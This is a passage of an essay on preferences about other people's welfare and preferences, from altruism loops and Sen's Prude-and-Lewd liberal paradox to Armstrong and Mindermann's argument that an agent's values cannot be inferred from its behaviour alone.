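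Longer chains magnify this effect. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) argue in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* that a truly altruistic generation would let later generations judge their own welfare, and so would care about their total utility, including what they gain from caring about their own descendants. Suppose each generation gives a weight of 0.3 to the total utility of the next, 0.15 to that of the one after, and half as much at each further step. It then gives weights of 0.3, 0.24 and 0.192 to the next three generations' own consumption. The second weight is 0.24 instead of 0.15 because the next generation also cares about its children.

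Even so, the weight falls by 70 per cent between the present generation and its children, but by only 20 per cent at each later step. Fels and Zeckhauser trace the ideal of treating this first step like any other to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. They prove that a generation that cares about total utility can't meet this ideal, because the solution would again require dividing by zero. In their model, generations that care about each other's total utility have to be somewhat selfish.

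The distinction also matters when b can change. With a at 0.5, Tomas's satisfaction is 4.5 if Ines doesn't care about him and 6 if b is 0.5. He therefore has a reason to want her to care about him, which is a preference about her preferences in the strict sense. If he has a terrible evening and u1 is −4, his satisfaction is −3.5 if she doesn't care and −4.67 if she does, because her distress also makes him unhappy. Many people who are seriously ill do worry about upsetting their friends, although most of them would presumably not want their friends to stop caring. This result depends on where zero is on the scale, so adding a constant to u1 can change whether Tomas wants Ines to care about him, even though it never changes how he ranks restaurants.

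### Caring about what kind of person someone is

Tomas's weight on Ines has so far been a fixed number, but people tend to care more about those who care about others. Jamison's model also uses fixed weights, and it gives the unexpected result that a person may need to care more about an altruist than about an egoist to cooperate with them. Suppose that two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 0, if both defect, each gets −6, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −9. Each person's weights on their own payoff and on the other's satisfaction add up to 1. A person then needs a weight of more than 0.25 on the other's satisfaction to cooperate with an egoist, but more than 0.4 to cooperate with an altruist whose two weights are equal.

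Jamison's result comes from making the weights add up to 1, which means that an altruist's own losses count only half as much as an egoist's. In Tomas's and Ines's equations, where u2 always counts in full, Tomas would need the same weight, one third, to cooperate whether or not Ines cared about him. Jamison instead explains the result by saying that defecting against an altruist hurts her less, because the defector's gain consoles her. But at the point where a person is undecided, defecting doesn't make him any more satisfied overall, so she has nothing to be consoled by.

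In a 1998 model, the economist David Levine made the weight depend on the other person directly. Everyone has a basic level of altruism, which is negative for spiteful people. The weight that a person with level A gives to the payoff of someone with level B is

(A + λB)/(1 + λ),

where λ measures how much the other person's character matters. Suppose Tomas's level is 0.4 and λ is 0.5. He gives a weight of 0.4 to someone like himself, 0.1 to someone whose level is −0.5, and slightly less than zero to someone whose level is −0.9.

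This could explain why responders in the ultimatum game rejected 8/2 more often when the proposer had passed over 5/5. An ungenerous choice suggests a low level of altruism, so the responder cares less about the proposer and may be willing to give up money to hurt him. According to Jamison, Levine fitted the model to data from ultimatum games and centipede games, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game, and then tested it on other games with some success. This is evidence that the formula is useful, but it doesn't prove that people think this way.

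Levine avoids any loop by assuming that people care about each other's payoffs rather than each other's satisfaction, and that their concern depends on the other person's *basic* altruism rather than the weight that person ends up giving them. Levine's formula is also linear, so a dictator dividing $10 would keep everything or give everything away, whereas many real dictators share some of it. Jamison avoids this problem with a curved formula, in which the dictator values an average of his own payoff and the geometric mean of both payoffs. The dictator then keeps $8.54, close to the average in experiments.

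Gul and Pesendorfer, who defended mindless economics, later developed a more general theory in which a person's preferences can depend on the other person's whole character. A character, or "type", includes how someone would treat every type of person, so describing one type requires describing the others. They handle this circularity by building types up in levels. The lowest level describes people without referring to anyone's type, and each higher level describes how people respond to differences established at lower levels. Their main result gives a condition under which a collection of types can be built this way, assuming that people's only hidden differences are their preferences.

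The condition excludes some natural-sounding collections. Suppose there are two types of people, and each is generous to its own type and mean to the other. Swapping the names of the two types leaves this description unchanged, so nobody could tell from it which type Ines is. Suppose we add a third type who is generous to everyone. If one of the original types is generous to these people and the other is mean to them, there is a real difference between the two. Without the third type, the original two are like the couple who each want only whatever the other wants, because each type's description refers to the other and nothing else gives it any content.

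### Preferences at every level

Tomas might also have preferences about Ines's preferences about his preferences, and so on. *Universal recursive preference structures* (Pivato, 2024) shows how to describe preferences at every level at once, though it does so for one person reflecting on her own preferences.

If someone can choose what to like, she presumably chooses using her second-order preferences. But she may want to choose those too, which requires third-order preferences, and so on without end. Preferences also need to be ranked together with outcomes, not separately. In Pivato's example, one person prefers scotch to bourbon and another prefers bourbon to scotch. It makes sense to ask whether it is better to be the first with a glass of bourbon or the second with a glass of scotch, and answering requires ranking combinations of a taste and a drink.

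Pivato replaces the endless hierarchy of preferences about preferences with a set of types. A person of each type ranks every combination of a type and an outcome. Her ranking therefore covers drinks, which type to be, and, because people of every other type also rank types, preferences at all the higher levels. A combination is "recursively optimal" if a person of the type in it ranks no other combination higher. Several combinations can be recursively optimal. For example, a scotch drinker with a scotch and a bourbon drinker with a bourbon may each think her own life is the best there is, and the theory gives no way to choose between them.

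With finitely many types, there can't be a type for every possible ranking. Two types and two drinks make four combinations, which have 24 strict orderings, and adding a third type makes six combinations with 720 orderings. Having infinitely many types isn't enough by itself, because the set of rankings is always larger than the set of types. Pivato avoids this problem by allowing only continuous preferences. If a person with continuous preferences prefers one combination to another, she still does after a small enough change to either.

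The main theorem is that a universal structure then exists. Every other structure of this kind fits into it in exactly one way, and each permitted ranking belongs to exactly one type. The theorem covers, among other cases, any finite set of outcomes and any range of amounts that includes its endpoints. It also allows people to leave some combinations unranked. Even with two drinks, the universal structure has more types than there are whole numbers.

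The theorem shows that one can describe preferences about preferences at every level without contradiction. It doesn't show that anybody has such preferences, and Pivato presents it as an account of how an ideally rational person would choose her preferences, not of how people form them. It also doesn't cover Tomas and Ines, because a type includes preferences only about one's own type, not about another person's. And because the theorem uses rankings, it has no weights like a and b that could be too large.

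### Is the loop a paradox?

Tomas's satisfaction can depend on something that depends on Tomas's satisfaction, just as two playing cards can lean against each other, with each card's position depending on the other's. A circular description is harmless if exactly one state of affairs fits it. When ab is less than 1, exactly one pair of numbers fits the equations for any dinner, so the loop is only a fixed-point condition, meaning that the numbers must reproduce themselves when put back into the equations.

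Having one solution isn't enough, though, since weights of 2 also gave exactly one, and it was absurd. Jamison answers that people must be able to reach the solution by taking each other's feelings into account. This rules out −2 and −3, but it leaves open why couples who care more about each other than about themselves, as some surely do, don't become infinitely happy.

The most likely explanation is that their concern isn't linear. Suppose a and b are both 2, but nobody's mood can rise or fall by more than 10 points because of someone else. With u1 = 4 and u2 = 1, Tomas and Ines can settle at 14 and 11, where both are as happy for each other as they can be. They can also settle at −6 and −9, where each is as unhappy as possible about the other's unhappiness. The old solution, −2 and −3, still satisfies the equations, but the slightest change of mood would push them away from it. Where they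 settle depends on the mood in which they arrived, so the dinner no longer determines how satisfied they are.

Simon and colleagues report a different objection, which David Bell and Ralph Keeney raised in 2009. If Tomas enjoys his meal, that pleases Ines, which pleases Tomas, so his enjoyment counts more than once. Bell and Keeney therefore recommend counting only the friends' own enjoyment, u1 and u2. Simon and colleagues reply that one can solve the two equations directly, without infinitely many rounds of pleasure. That answers the worry about infinity but not the one about double counting. The friends' own enjoyment adds up to 5 and their overall satisfaction to 10, so anyone basing a public decision on such a total would have to choose which one to use.

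Whether the extra 5 points are real depends on what satisfaction is. If U1 only represents how Tomas ranks dinners, the extra points are an artefact of the notation, because dividing by 1 − ab doesn't change that ranking for a fixed pair of friends. By a behavioural test, then, Tomas may have the same preferences whether he takes pleasure in Ines's pleasure in his dinner or just cares about her dinner. If U1 measures what he feels, the extra points are a claim about his psychology that could be false.

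The first echo at least seems familiar. Suppose Tomas gets a job that is worth 4 points to him. If Ines never hears about it, his satisfaction rises by 4. If she does hear, it rises by 4/0.75, or 5.33, because she is pleased for him. People like telling good news to friends who will be glad. They may just enjoy talking about themselves, but one could test this by having someone else tell Ines and letting Tomas find out how delighted she was. If that also pleases him, his pleasure doesn't come only from talking about himself.

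It is much less likely that anyone feels the later echoes separately. With weights of 0.5, Tomas's pleasure in Ines's pleasure in his pleasure in her pleasure in his job is worth a quarter of a point, and he would have trouble keeping track of it. He doesn't need to, because if seeing Ines happy makes him happier, he is responding to her overall mood, which already includes the effect of his mood on hers.

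## The prude and the lewd reader

Tomas and Ines can each take pleasure in the other's dinner without making anyone else worse off. But a town or country has to make one decision for everybody, and some members will have wishes about how the others should live. It could count those wishes along with the rest or ask each person only about his own life, but both policies have awkward results.

### Two men and one book

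*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) describes two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of a book, which the economics website Econlib identifies as *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
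|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen considered two principles for turning such rankings into a ranking for society. Minimal liberty requires that at least two people each have some personal matter on which society's ranking follows their preference alone. Here, Prude should decide whether Prude or nobody reads the book, and Lewd should decide whether Lewd or nobody reads it. The Pareto principle requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, society's ranking also places it higher.

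Prude would rather leave the book alone than read it, so by minimal liberty society ranks nobody reading it above Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than leave it alone, so society ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle society ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it. These three rankings form a circle, so whichever option society picks, it ranks another above it. Kate's preferences about her Sunday mornings were also circular, but Prude's and Lewd's are each consistent. Sen proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy both principles for every set of rankings people might have.

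Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a retelling in which the two men agree that Prude alone will read the book. Lewd wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to read it himself, and Prude thinks the book less dangerous in his own hands. The retelling's claim that the Pareto principle requires this result is slightly too strong. The principle rules out Lewd reading the book, but it doesn't favour Prude reading it over leaving it on the shelf, because Prude would rather leave it there. He accepts the deal only because Lewd would otherwise take the book home.

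### If Lewd wants Prude to enjoy it

Both men in Sen's example rank acts. Lewd wants Prude to read the book, and would be just as pleased if Prude hated it. Suppose instead that Lewd wants Prude to like it. He would get nothing from watching Prude suffer through it, and would rather read it himself. Prude thinks coming to enjoy such books would be the worst thing that could happen to him.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
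|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it and hates it | Lewd reads it | Prude reads it and loves it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it and loves it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it and hates it |

The circle has gone because it depended on both men preferring that Prude read the book, and they no longer agree on that. Prude's present taste allows only three of the four outcomes, and minimal liberty ranks these without conflict: Lewd reading first, nobody reading second and Prude reading last. The two men still agree that nobody reading the book is better than Prude hating it, but Prude's own liberty already gives that ranking.

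Prude and Lewd can also no longer make a deal, because Prude can promise to read a book but not to enjoy it, just as Bob can promise Amy to do the dishes but not to want to. Lewd would have to change Prude's taste, perhaps by lending him something milder first. Prude's right to decide what he reads gives him little protection against that, because he would be choosing to read each book.

The circle can return if Prude minds conversion less. Suppose he would rather learn to love the book than let Lewd read it, but would still prefer that nobody read it. Both men then rank Prude loving the book above Lewd reading it. In society's ranking, Lewd's liberty puts Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and Prude's liberty puts nobody reading it above Prude loving it. So in this version, whether society's ranking is consistent depends on what Prude thinks about a possible change in his own tastes.

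If Lewd did convert him, the conflict would probably disappear. Prude would want to read the book, Lewd would want him to, and nobody would have to give up a right. But before the conversion, Prude would have considered this the worst outcome, so their new agreement is a poor reason to think the conversion was a good idea.

### Giving up a right, or a say

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed solving Sen's original problem by letting people waive their rights. Under his rule, a person waives a right if using it would lead, through other people's rights and preferences that everyone shares, to an outcome he likes no better than the one he rejected. If Prude used his right to refuse the book, Lewd would use his own right to read it, and Prude likes that less than reading it himself. So Prude waives his right, which breaks the circle, and he reads the book.

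This is sensible if Prude would make that bargain. But once he has the book, he would rather not read it, and Lewd can't easily tell whether he is reading or just turning pages. Sen objected that someone would have to enforce the agreement, and sending officials to check whether a man is reading a novel doesn't seem very liberal. Prude may also refuse to bargain because he thinks that what Lewd reads is none of his business, however much he dislikes it.

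Sen developed this last possibility in several papers of the 1970s, where he suggested that people can rank rankings, including their own. Lewd's ranking puts making Prude read the book first, but he could imagine having a ranking that covered only his own reading, and think society should use that one instead. Sen showed that the two principles no longer conflict if the Pareto principle applies only to preferences that people want society to count, and at least one person is willing to have society ignore those of his preferences that go against other people's rights.

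If either man withdraws his preference about whether Prude or Lewd should read the book, that preference no longer has everyone's support. Only the two liberties remain, so Lewd reads the book. Under Gibbard's solution, Prude reads it instead. Both solutions remove the circle, but a society has to choose between respecting the bargain the men would make and respecting their wish to mind their own business.

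Wanting society to ignore a preference is different from wanting not to have it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wishes his craving would go away, but Lewd may enjoy wanting to corrupt Prude and only think that a government shouldn't help him do it. Sen's argument doesn't require Lewd to think even this, and if both men are proud of their meddling, the social ranking is still circular.

### A pool or a theatre

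Ronald Dworkin thought a government should count only people's personal preferences, which are about what they get themselves, and leave out their external preferences even if they object. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy illustrates his view with a person who wishes to be rich and also wishes someone else to be poor. A government that adds up preferences should count both people's wishes to be rich, but not the first person's wish that the other be poor. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences was a form of double counting and denied people the equal concern and respect their government owed them.

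The charge is easiest to understand when the external preferences favour other people. Suppose nine people vote on whether their town should build a swimming pool or a theatre. Three want a pool for themselves and four want a theatre for themselves. The other two would use neither, but want the swimmers to have a pool. The pool wins five to four. Without those two votes, the theatre would win four to three. On Dworkin's view, the swimmers' wish for a pool has counted once in their own votes and again in their supporters' votes.

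In a 1979 essay reprinted in *Rights* (Nino 1992), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody's preference counts twice in a case like this. Each swimmer has one vote and so does each supporter. Double counting would mean giving one person two votes and another only one. Hart thought that ignoring the supporters, which he called "undercounting", would itself treat people unequally.

Hart is right about the votes, but the result is still open to a complaint about popularity. More people would use the theatre than the pool, and the pool wins because the swimmers have two well-wishers and the theatregoers have none. Someone who thinks that people's shares of public money shouldn't depend on how many others are fond of them can object to this without claiming that anyone voted twice. The case for double counting would be somewhat better if the town added up satisfaction instead of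 votes, since Bell and Keeney's worry about Ines's pleasure in Tomas's pleasure would then apply again.

The seriousness of the complaint depends on what the vote is for. If the town wants to know how much each building would be used, the two supporters have voted on a different question. But they may believe that every child in the town ought to learn to swim. In that case they are giving their opinion about what the town should do, and limiting residents to voting on what they would use themselves would take away most of their say in how the town is governed.

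### When the two voters are hostile

Suppose the same two people vote for the pool because they look down on theatregoers and want them to go without. The pool still wins by five to four, and the ballots look the same. According to Hart, there is now no double counting even in Dworkin's loose sense, because these two aren't supporting anyone else's wish. If something is wrong with their votes, it is what they want, not the fact that they want it for other people.

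Hart also doubted that a majority which restricts a minority's freedom must regard the minority as inferior. The majority may just be larger. It may think the minority mistaken or sinful, and even act out of concern for them. In his example, heterosexuals who wanted nothing for themselves may well have tipped the balance in favour of the 1967 reform that legalised some homosexual acts in England, over the opposition of other heterosexuals. Both groups had external preferences, and it is hard to see how counting those preferences treated anyone unequally. A rule against external preferences would have excluded those of the reform's heterosexual supporters as well as those of its opponents.

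Dworkin knew that ballots don't reveal motives, so he didn't propose sorting through them. He thought people should have a right to a particular freedom, such as freedom of worship, when external preferences would be likely to decide a vote against it. Hart found this a strange basis for rights. As a society became more tolerant, hostile votes would become less likely, and people would have fewer rights. The argument would also give people no rights against a tyrant who never claimed to be serving the general welfare. Personal preferences can threaten freedom too, for example when a majority wants to suppress speech because it is bad for business. Hart concluded that some freedoms matter too much in people's lives to depend on a count of preferences, whether personal or external. Sartorius (1981), in *Dworkin on Rights and Utilitarianism*, similarly argues that Dworkin comes too close to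 utilitarianism to take rights as seriously as he should.

The line between personal and external preferences is also hard to draw. Dworkin considered a white man who wants only white company. The man's wish is about his own life, but Dworkin treated it as external because it rests on a prejudice against black people. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because that would improve his own chance of getting in, and Dworkin treated this wish as personal. The applicant would do black students just as much harm as the prejudiced man would, yet a government that followed the rule would count his preference.

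Preferences about other people's preferences are hard to classify as either personal or external. Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* gives the example of people who enjoy pornography but would strongly prefer that their children not share the taste. Their wish is about what their children like, not what their children will get or do. But if the reason for ignoring external preferences is that other people's lives are their own, that reason applies at least as strongly to preferences about what other people like.

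### Leaving some preferences out

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion. In his version of utilitarianism, a decision-maker adds up people's preferences but leaves out the antisocial ones, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

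Two residents have wishes about what others want. Rosa would like her neighbours to value their own freedom, and wants the school to teach children to argue with their teachers. Victor would like the members of a religious minority to be ashamed of their faith, and wants the school to use a textbook that mocks it. If Dworkin's exclusion were extended to wishes about preferences, it would leave out both residents' wishes. Harsanyi's would leave out Victor's if he acts from malice, but keep Rosa's and those of the two people who voted for the pool to please the swimmers.

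This seems a better result, but it depends on people's motives, which they can hide. Victor could learn to talk like a worried friend, as Yusuf's neighbours learned to talk like traditionalists. He might even be sincere. If he believes that the minority's faith will send its members to hell, he may want them to be ashamed of it for their own good, and Harsanyi's exclusion wouldn't apply to him.

Prude might also mean well and be honestly worried about what the book will do to Lewd. Harsanyi's proposal would solve Sen's problem only if at least one of the men was malicious. If Lewd just likes to see Prude squirm, society can ignore his wish and the circle breaks, but if he thinks Prude would be happier with fewer inhibitions, his wish counts and the circle remains. The official British report on obscenity that Dworkin discusses held that nobody would have any real liberty if other people's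 distress at the mere thought of an act could justify stopping it. On that view, Prude's distress can't justify stopping Lewd from reading the book, whether or not Prude means well.

In 1986 the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". He distinguished it from rights, which limit what a group may decide after it has counted everything, whereas laundering changes what it counts. He argued that laundering needn't be disrespectful, because we count preferences out of respect for the people who hold them, and that same respect gives us a reason to ignore preferences that degrade someone. People may also want some of their own preferences ignored. A man ashamed of his prejudices, for example, might be relieved that his town ignores them.

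Goodin's argument applies to Victor more easily than Harsanyi's, because a textbook that mocks people's faith degrades them even if Victor means well. If Victor is ashamed of his wish, he has a second-order preference that supports ignoring it. If he is proud of it, only the argument from respect is left, and he won't accept that he is being disrespectful. Goodin also thought that people often launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. That may be true, but the men in Riyadh would also have spoken differently in public without changing their preferences.

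Rosa's wish passes both tests, but some of her neighbours might still resent it. A woman who likes to follow her elders' advice may not want Rosa's help in becoming independent, and may see Rosa as much like Lewd. One difference is that if Rosa's neighbours came to value their own freedom, they would have a reason to resist her and could use that freedom to ignore her opinions, whereas the people Victor shamed would find it harder to stand up to him. This is a reason to prefer Rosa's wish, but it concerns the content of the wish, as Hart thought it would have to. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, likewise discusses external preferences separately from altruistic and antisocial ones.

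### Each person sovereign over his own life

A theorem shows how much a society must ignore if it always lets people decide what affects only themselves. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, describes a social outcome as a list with one entry per person, such as what that person reads, earns or experiences. People and society both rank gambles over these lists, as von Neumann and Morgenstern described.

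Mori assumes that each person's preferences satisfy mutual independence. Suppose two gambles give someone the same chances of each outcome for himself, and give everyone else the same joint chances, and differ only in how his outcomes go together with theirs. Mutual independence requires him to be indifferent between them. It follows that his utility is a sum of two parts:

uᵢ(x) = sᵢ(xᵢ) + oᵢ(x₋ᵢ).

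Here xᵢ is his own outcome and x₋ᵢ is everyone else's. The function sᵢ represents his self-regarding preferences, and oᵢ represents his preferences about other people's outcomes.

The other axiom is individual sovereignty. If two gambles differ only in one person's chances, society must rank them as that person does. A seat-belt law can violate this even if the passenger and society both want to avoid injuries, because society may be more cautious about the risk than the passenger is.

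The main result is that, given mutual independence, society satisfies sovereignty exactly when its utility is

u₀(x) = a₁s₁(x₁) + a₂s₂(x₂) + … + aₙsₙ(xₙ),

with every weight a positive. Preferences about other people have disappeared, except that they may help to set the weights.

The proof changes one person's outcome at a time. At each step, the social ranking of that person's outcomes must match his own. Because the rankings cover gambles, they must also agree on how much better one outcome is than another, up to a single multiplying factor, which is his weight. Any social outcome can be turned into any other by a series of such steps, and adding them up gives the formula.

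We can apply it to Prude and Lewd with invented numbers that fit Sen's rankings. Prude loses 1 point if he reads the book himself and 3 if Lewd reads it. Lewd gains 1 point if he reads it himself and 3 if Prude reads it.

| | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility | Total of everything | Total of self-regarding parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude reads it | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
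| Lewd reads it | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A society that adds up all preferences makes Prude read the book, because Lewd's pleasure in making him read it outweighs Prude's dislike of it. A sovereignty-respecting society lets Lewd read it, whatever positive weights it uses. Its ranking has no cycle, but it goes against a unanimous preference, since both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd. Mori accepts this and gives up the Pareto principle. Mori also reports a related, nearly opposite result by Eden and Piacquadio (2026). In their model, if society's welfare rises whenever any one person's utility rises, people's preferences about others determine nearly all of society's ranking.

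The theorem treats kind wishes just like meddlesome ones. The two people who supported the pool for the swimmers' sake would have no effect on the comparison, unless their concern affected the weights. If a rich woman votes to raise her own taxes because she cares about fairness, the comparison would likewise include the money she loses but not her satisfaction at the result.

Under the theorem, society can even rank a gift that both people want as worse than no gift. Suppose Rosa gives £100 to her friend Leo. She loses 5 points of her own enjoyment but values Leo having the money at 6, and Leo gains 4. With equal weights, society scores the gift at −5 + 4 = −1, leaving out Rosa's 6. Sovereignty doesn't protect the gift, because the gift changes outcomes for two people. Society would approve only if Leo's weight were more than 1.25 times Rosa's. The theorem is about how society ranks outcomes,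 not what it forbids, so it doesn't imply that anyone would stop Rosa. But someone who finds the ranking absurd has a reason to reject such a strong form of sovereignty.

### Where the weights come from

Mori's second theorem brings altruism back through the weights. It assumes that everyone cares at least slightly about everyone else and goes by the other person's own self-regarding preferences. This rules out Prude, who wants the opposite for Lewd of what Lewd wants for himself. The theorem also requires at least three people. Three further axioms determine society's weights. Under the first, if everyone has the same preferences, society has them too. Under the second, it doesn't matter who holds which preferences. Under the third, when a decision affects only some people, society considers only how everyone compares those people's gains and losses.

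Society therefore takes the geometric mean of everyone's comparisons. If three people count a benefit to Ben as worth 1, 2 and 4 times a certain benefit to Cara, society counts it as worth twice as much, because 2 is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4.

Society can still reject a policy that everyone favours. In one of Mori's examples, Ana gives all three people a weight of 1. Ben gives 1 to Ana and himself but only 1/8 to Cara, and Cara gives 1 to Ana and herself but only 1/8 to Ben. Society's weights are 1 for Ana and 1/2 for each of the others. Suppose a policy would take 17 points from Ana and give Ben and Cara 16 each. Ana's weighted total is −17 + 16 + 16 = 15, and Ben's and Cara's are each −17 + 16 + 2 = 1, so all three favour the policy. Society's total is −17 + 8 + 8 = −1, so society rejects it.

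Mori's more serious worry is that society would inherit people's prejudices. If most people care less about some group, its members get less weight, and someone with a large family or many friends may get more. Hart's reply about the pool doesn't answer this complaint, because the swimmers could still benefit from being well liked even though their supporters' preferences no longer count directly. Mori suggests that courts and constitutions, which respond less directly to what people want, may be justified partly as a protection against this.

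### Matching wallpaper

Mutual independence also excludes some ordinary preferences. In a case like one Gibbard described, Ana wants her wallpaper to be the same colour as Ben's, and Ben wants his to be different from hers. If each chooses their own wallpaper, then whatever the colours are, one of them will want to change. Society's ranking is therefore cyclic, even without the Pareto principle. Ana violates mutual independence because she would prefer a gamble in which she and Ben always match to one in which they never do, even if both gambles gave each of them an equal chance of yellow and white.

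Friends and couples have many preferences like Ana's. Tomas may care more about whether he and Ines like the same music than about whether she likes quartets. Mori's theorem doesn't apply to him, and he isn't obviously meddling.

Sovereignty can also fail to settle anything because no one's outcome can change without changing someone else's. If three people must divide three houses among them, one person can't move unless someone else moves too. Mori notes that the same is true when each person's outcome is their partner. Prude and Lewd don't have this problem with a single copy of the book because it can stay on the shelf, just as a fourth, empty house would let the three people move one at a time.

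The theorem covers preferences about other people's outcomes, but Lewd's wish that Prude enjoy the book is about Prude's taste. One could try to include this wish by counting Prude's taste as part of his outcome, since outcomes can include experiences. Society would then disregard the wish, like any other preference about someone else's outcome, and follow Prude's own ranking of the tastes he might have. But sovereignty assumes that Prude has one ranking. Before his conversion he ranks enjoying the book last, and afterwards he may well rank it first. A society that wants to defer to Prude about his tastes would still have to decide which ranking to follow.

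## A poker player and a helper

To respect Prude's preferences, a town first has to find out what they are, mostly by watching what he does. A hand of poker shows how little one action can reveal, even when the person acts sensibly.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes Alice playing Texas Hold'em against Bob (not Amy's husband). Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards on the table are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. This gives her a full house, which beats everything Bob could have except four tens. If every pair of unseen cards were equally likely, he would have a 1 in 990 chance of holding the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and let him take the pot, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

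She may want money and expect to win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, and expect to lose because he seems sure of himself.

| What Alice wants | If she expects to win the hand | If she expects to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | calls | folds |
| To flatter Bob by losing to him | folds | calls |

We can extend the original example. Suppose Alice wants Bob to want her, and would flatter him only if she thought it would work. Her actions then depend on her beliefs about both his preferences and the cards.

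| What Alice thinks attracts Bob | If she expects to win the hand | If she expects to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| People he can beat | folds | calls |
| People who can beat him | calls | folds |

If Alice thinks Bob is attracted to people who can beat him, she plays this hand exactly as she would if she wanted money. An observer who knew what she believed about the cards still couldn't tell whether she wanted to win the pot or attract Bob. The observer would also have to know what she thinks Bob likes, whether or not she is right.

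In the simpler case, suppose an observer thinks Alice is equally likely to want money or flattery, and suppose she makes the move in the table 90 per cent of the time. If he has no idea whether she expects to win, her call leaves the probability that she wants money at 50 per cent. If he is 80 per cent sure that she expects to win, her call raises it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. So what he learns about her wants depends on what he already assumed about her beliefs.

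Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an observer could usually tell what a human Alice wanted by watching her in other situations, such as one where she knew Bob's cards. But they argue that this works only because the observer already assumes a great deal about how people turn their wants into actions.

### What she wants and how she goes about it

Computer scientists call the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do "inverse reinforcement learning". Armstrong and Mindermann describe the problem by splitting a person into two parts. The reward, R, represents what she wants, and gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation. All her skill, biases and mistakes belong to the planner. If π is her policy, then

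p(R) = π.

Many existing methods use a planner chosen in advance. They often assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose better options over worse ones but sometimes make random mistakes. This assumption works badly for someone who keeps making the same mistake. For example, a man who always leaves too late for the station would seem to want to miss his train.

We can't work out Alice's reward from her policy alone, even if we try to infer the planner and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation, including those she will never face. Whatever reward he picks, there is a planner that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce her policy anyway.

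In a shorter post about the result, Armstrong lists five kinds of split that fit the same behaviour. For Alice, they might look like this.

| What Alice wants | How she goes about it |
|---|---|
| Money, mostly | Sensibly, with some ordinary human mistakes |
| To avoid money | By doing what a sensible person with the opposite wish would do, mistakes included |
| To do exactly what she does in every situation | Perfectly |
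| To do anything except what she does | By always picking the worst action available |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of actions |

A reward function under which Alice always acts perfectly is easy to construct. In every situation she could be in, the action she takes gets 1 and every other action gets 0. With these cards and this opponent, for example, calling gets 1 and folding gets 0. A planner that picks the action with the highest reward then reproduces everything she does. So does a planner that picks the lowest, if the sign of every reward is changed. Armstrong and Mindermann call both of these planner-reward pairs "degenerate", along with the pair in which she wants nothing.

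All five splits predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wanted to beat Alice at poker could use any of them. Another post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with two scientific theories that make all the same predictions, so a scientist can use either in practice. But the choice matters to someone who wants to help Alice, because he should help her win if she wants money and lose if she wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about how much worse off such a helper could leave her than if he had helped as well as possible. Whatever he does, some reward that fits her behaviour would make this loss at least half the largest loss possible under any reward.

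### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate explanations are about as simple as any that fit, even though the claim that Alice hates money and is hopeless at avoiding it seems needlessly complicated. If they are right, scientists' usual preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, doesn't justify rejecting that claim, which hardly anybody would believe.

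They measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy has 1,000,000 characters. Applying a planner to a reward that fits with it produces the policy, and the code for that step might take 100 characters, so no pair that fits can be shorter than about 999,900 characters. But adding two lines to the program for her policy also produces a pair that fits. One line gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the other picks the action with the highest reward. If these lines also take 100 characters, the pair has 1,000,100 characters, which is almost as short as possible.

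These numbers are invented, but the argument holds as long as the additions are short compared with the policy. The explanation that Alice wants to avoid money is also barely longer than the ordinary one, because it differs only by two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove it, that the ordinary explanation is much longer than the shortest ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A person's policy includes what she would pay after thinking about any given digits, but not what she would have paid if she had been thinking clearly, so the ordinary explanation has to add that for each product. People also disagree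 about what counts as thinking clearly. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a puzzle involving gambles. The participants gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the ordinary explanation of Alice is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This gap in their argument doesn't help much in practice, because anyone designing a language to favour the ordinary explanation would already have to know that explanation.

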